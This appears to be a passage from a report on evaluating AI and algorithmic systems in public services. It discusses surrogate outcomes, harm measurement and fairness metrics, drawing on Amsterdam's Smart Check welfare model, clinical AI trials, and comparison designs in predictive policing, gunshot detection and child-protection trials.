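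The trial left the size of any benefit uncertain. The researchers had planned for the failure rate to fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Their adjusted estimate was 5 fewer, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. That range includes both the benefit they had planned for and no benefit.

The two Penda studies can be reconciled if few treatment errors lead to treatment failure. The earlier study's figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 55 per cent of visits without the tool and 48 per cent with it. In the later trial, treatment failed in only about 2 per cent of patients. Even if errors caused every failure, only about one error in 28 led to one. At that rate, preventing errors in 7 per cent of visits would prevent about 2.6 failures per 1,000, which is well within the trial's range and too few for it to detect.

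This calculation assumes that the errors prevented were typical. The benefit would be larger if AI Consult mostly caught dangerous mistakes, and smaller if it mostly filled gaps in the notes. Either way, the number of errors prevented is a poor measure of the size of the benefit. Korom and colleagues projected that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda, which by the same calculation would mean about a thousand fewer treatment failures.

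Officers' responses to the tool may also have limited its effect. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent.

Other measures in the same trial would support different conclusions about benefit. Patients were equally satisfied with and without AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run, so a clinic concerned only with its drug bill might call the tool a success. But Agweyu and colleagues made that comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the other costs of owning the system.

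### One tool judged in five ways

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a similar tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that compared several measures on the same patients. A health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan and then revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians did the same for 59 of the patients, using only the written notes. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms.

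| Measure | Result with the tool |
|---|---|
| Health workers' opinion | They thought it helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Changes to care plans | They changed the prescription for 54% of patients |
| Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 patients | Share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points |
| Physicians who had examined the same 59 patients | Share fell by 4 points, which could be chance |
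| Laboratory tests | No significant change in how often plans gave the right treatment |

If the trial had stopped at any of the first three rows, its results would have supported using the tool. The treating physicians found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans in the main sample, but the tool lowered that share by only about one percentage point. The laboratory results suggest why. For example, the model's advice led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, and only one came back positive. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

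The treating physicians were not necessarily right. The academics had more training, and Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics saw more value in treating it, while the physicians at the clinic may have doubted that treatment would solve the problem the patient had come with. The 59 patients were also unusual, because the researchers chose cases where the treating physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. Since no patient received the care in the health workers' plans, the study could not measure the tool's effect on health.

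### When a surrogate is good enough

Researchers use surrogates because final outcomes can take too long to measure. In the Kenyan trial, 2,000 sets of notes were enough to show a clear improvement in record-keeping. Only 31 patients died or went to hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events. It enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, so at that pace the larger trial would have taken more than two years. By then the clinics would probably have moved to a newer model.

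A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still harm the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they believed led to sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died more often than those who took a placebo.

A surrogate can be trusted if earlier trials have shown that improving it also improves the outcome that matters, preferably with several kinds of treatment. A correlation between the two is not enough. Careful clinicians may write fuller notes and also have healthier patients, but that doesn't show that software which fills out the notes will make anyone healthier. The system should also have no way to improve the surrogate without helping the patient, and no way to harm the patient that the surrogate would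 miss. Ratings of notes don't meet these conditions for a tool that helps write them, because the tool can improve the notes without helping the patient.

Blood pressure comes much closer to passing that test. Trials of many drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes, and a nurse can measure it without reading anything the software wrote. If the academic physicians in Kano were right about their patients, the benefit would appear as fewer strokes years later, and a trial that followed patients for 14 days would miss it. A check-up after a few months could show whether their blood pressure had fallen. The Kenyan trial gives little reason to expect AI Consult to have that effect. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 per cent of the adults in that analysis, compared with 5.5 per cent for officers without it, a difference that was not significant.

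## Measuring harm and who bears it

A trial that measures only a system's benefits can miss harm to people who were never going to gain from it. An algorithm that chooses which welfare applications to investigate may save the agency money, but its mistakes harm honest applicants. To measure that harm, the agency has to count the mistakes and find out which groups they affect. Amsterdam did both for a model called Smart Check and let outsiders examine the results.

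### What Amsterdam wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for welfare benefits and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payments may be late during the investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes Harry Bodaar, a city adviser, as saying that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

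The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The aims were to investigate fewer people, raise the share of investigations that proved justified, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection, since people who receive benefits in error may have to repay them.

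Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the national scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed the benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, although other features can still be correlated with them. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, identifies two weaknesses in these data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about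 7 per cent of the people on benefits. The labels also depended on subjective judgments, so the model could learn any prejudice the investigators had.

### The silent run

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

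The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but the model was more biased overall.

### Four measures of the same mistakes

Lighthouse Reports published four rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this first version of the model. Together, they are enough to calculate the outcomes per 1,000 applicants in each group. A "problem application" is one that the reviewers thought worth investigating, and all others are "sound".

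| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Problem applications flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Problem applications missed | 261 | 243 |
| Sound applications flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Sound applications left alone | 393 | 226 |

Each fairness measure calculates a different rate from these numbers. The model flagged 346 Dutch applicants (209 + 137), of whom 137, or 40 per cent, had sound applications. The same 137 people are 14 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 26 per cent of the 530 whose applications were sound.

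| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share: wrong flags among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: wrong flags among sound applications | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

A critic could point out that a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application was 70 per cent more likely to come under suspicion than a Dutch one. A defender could reply, also correctly, that a flag against a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right.

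The measures disagree because the reviewers found problems in 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. If *b* is the share of problem applications in a group and *f* is its false positive rate, then its false positive share is

*f* × (1 − *b*).

Two groups with different values of *b* cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false positive share unless the model produces no false positives. Suppose the city had reduced wrong flags against non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants. It would still have wrongly flagged 34 per cent of non-Dutch applicants with sound applications, compared with 26 per cent of Dutch applicants with sound applications. To equalise these percentages, the city would have had to cut wrong flags against non-Dutch applicants to 104 per 1,000, leaving Dutch applicants with more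 wrong flags per 1,000.

Reducing a model's bias on one definition can also reduce it on another, although Lighthouse Reports writes that it will always increase it. A model that made no mistakes would wrongly flag no one in either group. It would flag 47 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, a smaller gap than the first model's. The conflict arises when a city adjusts a model that still makes many mistakes, as Amsterdam did.

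All these rates depend on the reviewers being right. If they were quicker to see a problem in a non-Dutch person's paperwork, some wrong flags would appear in the table as correct ones, and the model would look fairer to non-Dutch applicants than it was. The same prejudice could explain why caseworkers appeared less likely to investigate non-Dutch people without cause.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

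Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of groundless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for its developers, recommends comparing false positives when an intervention can hurt people. It also gives a practical reason to use the false positive share, which is that it requires no information about people the model did not flag. Calculating the false positive rate requires knowing how many of those people's applications were sound, and an agency seldom investigates people it does not suspect.

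The false positive share is a reasonable measure of how much trouble a system causes a community, but a weaker measure of whether it treats an honest person fairly. An applicant who has filled in every form correctly may care less about the average burden on everyone of the same nationality than about the false positive rate, which is the risk that someone who has done nothing wrong is flagged. A city could report both measures and have experts check a random sample of unflagged applications to make the false positive rate reliable.

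None of the four measures shows how badly a wrong flag hurts someone. *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, describes a safeguard in the live pilot in which one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation before another began a full inquiry. Some wrong flags would have ended at that check with little harm to the applicant, while others could have led to a home visit and a late payment. A count of wrong flags is therefore a surrogate for harm, much as errors in patients' notes are a surrogate for illness.

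A count of wrong flags also leaves out harm to people the model scored but did not flag. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes how Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council, a body of residents and interest groups that advised the city on welfare. The council objected that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate, and in March 2022 it called for the project to stop. The city removed some variables, including age, and continued the project.

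### Correcting the model

The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias against people with a migration background. It gave more weight to problem applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for sound applications. The city then retrained the model on the reweighted data, in which the features common among non-Western applicants were less strongly associated with problem applications.

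The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But flags against Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often, and the correction widened this gap in the false discovery rate. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and it did not try to correct the bias against men.

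Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a model biased against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, and 1,600 applications would average 50 people per group.

Before the pilot, the city told the public that the model was better than its staff at choosing applications and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists these advantages but marks the system as out of use.

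### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city says it began in April. The bias returned, but mostly in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

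Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging an application was too low, because problem applications were much rarer in real life than in the training data. The first model's rates for Dutch applicants imply that it caught 44 per cent of their problem applications and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of their sound ones. At those rates, if only 70 of every 1,000 applications had problems, the model would flag roughly 31 of them and 240 sound ones. Nearly nine in ten flags would then be wrong, compared with four in ten in the published figures.

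A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The live applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, so that the reweighting corrected a pattern that was no longer there. Some of the change may also have been chance.

### Was the pilot a success?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, nevertheless calls the results positive on the chosen metrics. According to the summary, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. It adds that the analysis of bias was inconclusive and that politicians made the final decision. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot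 a failure because the model was biased and ineffective.

Lighthouse Reports has better evidence on effectiveness than the city does. If the number of investigations rises and the share that find a problem hardly changes, the number of groundless investigations must also rise, so the city and Lighthouse Reports cannot both be right about the same comparison. The city's summary gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports published its code and used counts that the city produced by running the journalists' tests on its own data. One weakness in this evidence is that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results when it reran the analysis.

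The city may be right to call the evidence on bias "inconclusive". Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would then have been wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more often than men, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. The real numbers of wrong flags may have been higher or lower, which would change that probability. A pilot of this size could detect only a large bias with any confidence, so it could not rule out a moderate one.

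Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain that it would prevent unintended discrimination. No trial can provide that certainty. A city can only decide how large a difference between groups it would tolerate and then collect enough cases to rule out a larger one. Amsterdam had not yet settled this. In October 2023, the month before Groot Wassink's decision, the city's executive accepted the regional audit office's recommendation to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias to seek, and planned to do so in the first half of 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

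Some people involved thought the city was holding the model to an unfair standard. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers the city had also found to be biased. The executive similarly argued in its letter that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. These are good reasons to examine the caseworkers, but weaker reasons to keep Smart Check. The city did promise a report on human bias, but Pulitzer Center found that it had postponed the report several times. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of people under investigation but increased it instead, which was reason enough to stop even if it had treated every group alike.

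The project cost Amsterdam roughly €535,000, including a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city learned that the model did not work before it had spent years using it. It could tell because it had decided in advance which harm to count.

### Adverse events in clinical trials

In drug trials, every hospital follows the same rules about which harms to count. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the drug caused it. Staff record the event before considering its cause, so a doctor who believes in the drug cannot leave out a heart attack by blaming it on the patient's age. Events that kill, threaten life, cause lasting disability or put someone in hospital count as serious, and staff must report them promptly to the trial's sponsor.

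Many large trials also use adjudication, in which a committee of specialists reads the records of each important event and classifies it by written definitions, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. The panel that judged treatment failures at Penda's clinics worked this way. Because staff record events in both groups, researchers can estimate how many the treatment added. If 30 patients in each group go to hospital, the treatment probably did not cause many of those admissions. If 60 go in the treatment group and 30 in the control group, it may well have caused many of them.

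Few police or welfare pilots appear to keep an equivalent record of wrongful stops or wrongful debts. Outside researchers produced the detailed public account of what happened after each match in London's facial recognition trials. Essex Police logs incorrect interventions, but only those someone notices. A force that followed clinical practice would record every stop that resulted from an alert, including how long it lasted and what the officers did, and would ask people outside the force to judge a sample.

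Public agencies find it harder than clinical researchers to learn about harm. A patient who falls ill during a trial can usually tell a doctor, and research staff call to ask about problems. A welfare applicant whose payment is late may never find out that an algorithm was involved, and a complaints procedure misses people who do not know they have grounds to complain. Some harms surface only after years, as many of the unlawful debts of Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

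Some abuses are obvious from a single case. Amsterdam halted a trial of police weapons searches in November 2022 as soon as it emerged that officers had searched people outside the agreed areas, including in a youth centre, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam ends stop-and-frisk trial because of police overreach* (2022). An unfair pattern of investigations is harder to see because each investigation can look justified on its own. Finding the pattern requires counting cases by group, which many agencies do not do. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) found no check for bias in the system that Dutch police used to forecast where crime would happen. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

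A welfare pilot could adapt the clinical method at modest cost. The agency would record any investigation, home visit, payment delay, debt and successful appeal for every applicant, flagged or not. Independent reviewers would then judge a random sample of applications without seeing the model's score or the applicant's name and nationality. Their judgments would show how many problems the model missed and reduce the influence of investigators' prejudices on the results. Comparing the recorded totals with those for applicants whom caseworkers screened would show how much harm the model added or prevented.

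Such a record protects people only if someone outside the agency can see it. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts that Sweden's social insurance agency refused to give journalists its recent fairness evaluations of a fraud model. In the Netherlands, an internal analysis found that the fraud unit of the benefits agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the press revealed the analysis in October, though the agency's board had had it since the previous December.

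## What the system is compared with

To determine what a system caused, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, which they call the counterfactual. Even a careful count of arrests, injuries or wrongful investigations does not show this. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual directly, because the same street cannot both have cameras and lack them in the same month. A trial therefore needs a comparison condition, which is what happens to similar cases without the system. Amsterdam compared Smart Check with its caseworkers before the live pilot but no longer had that comparison during live use.

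A field trial can compare results under the system with earlier results from the same place, results from places without the system, or results from a randomly chosen control group. In any of these designs, something else can look like an effect of the system, and the cheaper designs are usually more prone to this error.

### Before and after in Croydon

Between October 2025 and March 2026, London's police tested facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were down 21 per cent.

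The Metropolitan Police soon credited the cameras with the fall in crime. IET, an engineering institution, reported the force as saying the technology "led to" the reduction. In June 2026 the force announced that it would put cameras in the West End and Soho by December and speed up their introduction across London the following year. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* quotes the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, as saying the pilot had "delivered" the fall in crime along with the arrests.

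Comparing the same months of two years removes the effect of the season, but many other things can change in a year.

| What else could have lowered recorded crime | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Crime was falling across London | Similar town centres without cameras |
| The previous year was unusually bad | Several earlier years, or equally bad hotspots without cameras |
| More officers were on the street | The same number of officers without cameras |
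| Crime moved to nearby streets | Crime in the surrounding area |
| Victims or police reported fewer of the crimes that occurred | Hospital records or a survey of victims |

Comparing with the previous year is a particular worry because the force chose Croydon partly for being a crime hotspot. Suppose 100 town centres all have the same long-run average of about 200 robberies a year. The worst of them will record about 235 in a given year by luck alone. If the police put cameras there, robberies will probably return to about 200 the next year, a fall of 15 per cent, even if the cameras do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Croydon has probably had more crime than most places for a long time, so luck would explain less of its record than in this example, but it could still explain some of the fall.

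The presence of officers is another likely explanation for the fall in crime, because specialist and neighbourhood teams attended whenever the cameras ran. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests imply about 100 hours of operation, or just over 2 per cent of the six months. The cameras could have reduced crime at other times if they led to the arrest of a few prolific offenders, or if people did not know when the cameras were on. But it would be surprising if 100 hours of facial recognition had cut all crime by a tenth.

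The force may have used facial recognition in the earlier period too. It chose Croydon partly because previous deployments there had been successful, and those would have used cameras on vans. If any of them took place in the winter of 2024–25, the comparison is partly between two ways of using the same technology.

The force could have tested most of these explanations at once by listing 20 high-crime town centres, choosing ten at random to receive cameras and giving all 20 the same extra patrols. London-wide trends, regression to the mean and the added officers would then have affected both groups alike, so any difference in crime between them would have been due to the cameras or to chance. The cameras may well have reduced crime in Croydon, but the pilot cannot show whether they did.

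### Comparison areas and Indiana's welfare automation

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate much of the work of its welfare offices. Residents would apply for benefits and renew them online or through a call centre, with no caseworker of their own. The system was much cruder than modern AI, but its staged rollout made its effects unusually easy to measure. It reached 12 of the state's 92 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because of performance problems, so 33 counties never received it.

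Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of a system as

(change where the system arrived) − (change elsewhere).

One year after automation, enrolment in the automated counties had fallen relative to the other counties by 15 per cent for food stamps, 24 per cent for cash aid to poor families and 4 per cent for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Call centres had left tens of thousands of calls unanswered, and a single missing document could lead to a refusal. Some of the people who lost benefits may not have been entitled to them, since overpayments also fell. But people who lost benefits in the automated counties tended to be poorer than those who lost them elsewhere.

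A before-and-after study would have missed much of this harm, because a recession was pushing more people onto food stamps across the state. Six months after automation, the share of residents receiving them had fallen by 10 per cent in the first 12 counties but by 3 per cent or less in the later ones, where rising need hid most of the loss. Medicaid enrolment grew in the automated counties, but more slowly than in the others.

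Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups of counties would have followed parallel trends without the system. This assumption might not have held in Indiana, because officials had left the most populous areas for later, and the automated counties were smaller, poorer and more rural. So Wu and Meyer left out the two largest counties, which had no close equivalents among the automated ones. They found that food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years before automation. Adding counties just across the state border to the comparison group hardly changed the results.

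The study also includes placebo tests on programs that IBM did not handle, where automation should have made little difference. Enrolment in Social Security pensions and Medicare, health insurance for older people, hardly differed between the groups. Enrolment in disability payments and free school meals fell by 2 to 3 per cent in the automated counties, perhaps because caseworkers were no longer there to mention them. The falls might instead reflect a difference in trend between the groups. That difference would be too small to explain the losses in food stamps and cash aid, but it could account for much of the 4 per cent loss in Medicaid. The Medicaid estimate is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for neighbouring counties having been automated together.

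State officials could have made a rough version of this comparison before the third wave went ahead in May 2008. By April, food stamp receipt had fallen by a tenth in the first 12 counties, with no matching fall in the counties that still had caseworkers.

### Gunshot detection

Comparison areas are harder to find when a city gives a system to all of its worst-affected neighbourhoods. Gunshot detection systems use microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police without waiting for a call. Chicago installed one across about three square miles in 2012 and, from 2017, extended it in ten more phases to nearly 137 square miles.

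In *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) compared the police districts that received sensors with a "synthetic control", a mix of areas without the system, weighted to resemble the treated districts before the sensors arrived. They found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, serious gun crime in general or calls about shots fired, but the police did recover more guns.

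Studies in other cities have found better results. Connealy and colleagues cite one in Cincinnati that found 46 per cent fewer gun assaults where there were sensors, and one in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that found about 24 per cent less violent gun crime. The technology may work better in some cities, but researchers also choose different comparison areas. Cities usually put sensors where shootings are most common, so the areas without them have fewer shootings. If shootings then fall across a city and fall fastest in its most violent areas, the sensors will appear to have worked.

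Chicago's result deserves more weight than most because the system started on 11 different dates, so a coincidence on any one of them would have had limited influence. The result also fits the wider evidence. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025), a review of the leading system by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, finds proven benefits to investigations but unclear effects on crime.

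Cities have rarely waited for such studies. Chicago's mayor announced in February 2024 that the city would end the system, a couple of weeks after members of his administration heard these findings, but he had promised to cancel it during his campaign. Detroit's council voted 5–4 to expand its system in 2022. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, a study of the first two years was still under peer review as the city's four-year, $7 million contract approached its end in June 2026.

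### Randomised places and days

A random draw removes the need to argue about which areas are similar enough. Any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and statisticians can calculate their likely size. In the 2010s, several police departments used random draws to test predictive policing, in which software uses past crimes to forecast where future ones will happen. The trials differed in what they held constant.

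| City | What chance decided | With the system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Which of six districts | Overtime patrols guided by forecasts | Overtime patrols guided by maps of recent crime |
| Los Angeles | Which days | Patrols guided by forecasts | Patrols guided by a crime analyst's map |
| Philadelphia | Which of 20 districts | Forecasts, with or without a dedicated car | Usual policing without forecasts |

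In Shreveport, Louisiana, three police districts received crime forecasts for blocks about 400 feet across, and three similar districts used ordinary crime maps. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) compared property crime over seven months with the same months of the previous year. Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with the forecasts and 24 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

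Shreveport did not test the forecasts as planned. Commanders were supposed to agree on a common way of using them at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place. In two districts, dedicated patrols worked the forecast blocks, while in the third, the officers who worked them also answered ordinary calls. Overtime in the forecast districts fell from about 1,200 hours a month at first to about 400 in the last four months. The forecasts may also have added little, since officers looking at new maps remarked that they already knew where the hot spots were.

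For the Los Angeles trial, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, borrowed a method from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Their software estimated the rate of crime in each box on a map at time *t* as

*μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where *μ* is the box's long-term rate and the sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime, at time *tᵢ*. The number *θ* sets the size of the increase and *ω* how quickly it fades.

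Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes for every shift, each 150 by 150 metres. A random draw then decided which map the officers would receive. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Over 510 days in three police divisions, the same officers policed the same neighbourhoods with both kinds of map, which is not possible in a comparison between districts.

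The trial's best-known result, a 7.4 per cent reduction in crime, comes from Mohler and colleagues' estimate of how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes on days with the software's map. It is not the difference between those days and days with the analyst's map. The reduction was statistically significant on the software's days. On the analyst's days it was less than half as large and not significant, but this does not show that the two effects differ.

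The time officers spent in the boxes was also not randomized. They went there when they had time to spare, which was probably less often on days with a lot of crime. More patrol time would then coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented none. This bias should affect both kinds of day, so the difference between them is better evidence for the software than the 7.4 per cent figure.

The same paper reports a trial in Kent, England, but that was only a silent test of accuracy, so the reduction in crime comes from Los Angeles alone. Across both places, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the software's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. Several of the researchers also held a stake in PredPol, the company that sold the software.

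*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of using crime forecasts with usual policing. Some districts only told officers about the forecast areas at the start of a shift, some also sent a dedicated marked car, and some also sent an unmarked one. Property crime in and around the forecast areas was 31 per cent lower with marked cars than with usual policing, but the trial had too little statistical power to rule out chance (*p* = 0.208). Neither of the other approaches produced a meaningful reduction. No district sent a marked car to places chosen without the software, so even a real reduction might have been entirely due to the car.

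The maker of HunchLab, the program used in Philadelphia, sold it to the gunshot detection company ShotSpotter in 2018. Kent stopped using PredPol that year, and Los Angeles stopped in 2020. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. None of the three trials had shown convincingly that forecasts reduced crime more than a good map of recent offences would.

### Randomised cases

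When a system advises on one person or family at a time, a trial can randomly choose the cases in which it is used. Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of possible abuse or neglect a year and cannot investigate them all. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a county where teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of being removed from home.

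The trial covered 4,681 referrals. When social workers could see a score, the children later had 29 per cent fewer hospitalisations for injuries, a difference of 6 percentage points, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The outcome measure is strong because doctors record the injuries and the agency doesn't control what they write.

A test of the score's accuracy could not have predicted this result, because the teams chose to investigate the families of children at greater risk of harm, whether or not the scores were high. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score summarized a family's history, which left the teams more attention for the new allegation and for details such as which adult had custody.

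*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but treated lower-risk children much as before. The score also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

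Together, the two trials make a good case that such scores can help, much better than any before-and-after study could. But the scores worked differently in the two places. In Grimon and Mills's county, children with high scores did not receive more investigations or services, while in Northampton the highest-risk children received more services. A third county could not be sure which pattern to expect. Later reports are also a weaker outcome than injuries, because moving a child to foster care changes who can report maltreatment as well as how safe the child is.

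### Current practice or a cheaper alternative

Current practice is the natural comparison when an agency's only choice is to keep it or replace it, but a poor one when the new system comes with extra staff or attention that the agency could have provided without it. If Philadelphia's police can send a marked car to hot spots they already know about, the forecasts have to produce better results than those patrols would. The trials in Shreveport and Los Angeles used this harder comparison, which may be one reason their results were less impressive than vendors' claims.

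No one has yet tested the child protection scores this way. If the score in Grimon and Mills's trial helped mainly by sparing workers a search through old records, a one-page summary of those records might have helped as much without any prediction, and it would be easier to explain to a family. The county could have compared the two by adding a third group of families whose workers received only the summary, although splitting the same referrals three ways would have left fewer in each group.

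Even a beneficial system can be the wrong choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. At advertised prices, Chicago's gunshot detection cost $8.8 million to $12.3 million a year. Connealy and colleagues suggest that police who want to reduce crime may do better investing in other options, though their study did not test any. A trial could, for example, compare buying the sensors with spending the same money on detectives.

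The alternative should be one the agency would really adopt. It would be unfair to reject a risk score for doing worse than a panel of experts with an hour for each family if the real alternative is a team with a few minutes for each.

### What to randomise, and how the groups mix

The unit of randomisation is what is randomly assigned to one group or the other, such as a family, a worker, a day or a district. A trial that uses smaller units can compare more of them. But people and information move more easily between small units, and this contamination can distort the result in either direction.

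Contamination often hides a real effect. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the same 170 or so workers handled families with and without scores. A worker who learned from the scores to check who had custody might have started checking for every family. The comparison group would then have benefited too, and the trial would have understated the scores' effect. Assigning workers to groups, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did, reduces this problem but introduces differences between workers. In Shreveport, districts sometimes borrowed officers from one another and commanders discussed crime at shared meetings, so news of the forecasts may have reached the comparison districts.

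Displacement does the opposite and can make a system look effective when it has prevented no crime. Suppose two town centres would each have had 100 robberies, and cameras in one move ten of them to the other. The centre with cameras has 90 robberies and the other has 110. Robbery appears to be 18 per cent lower with cameras, but the total is still 200. A trial can guard against this by leaving a gap between the areas it compares and counting crimes in the gap as well.

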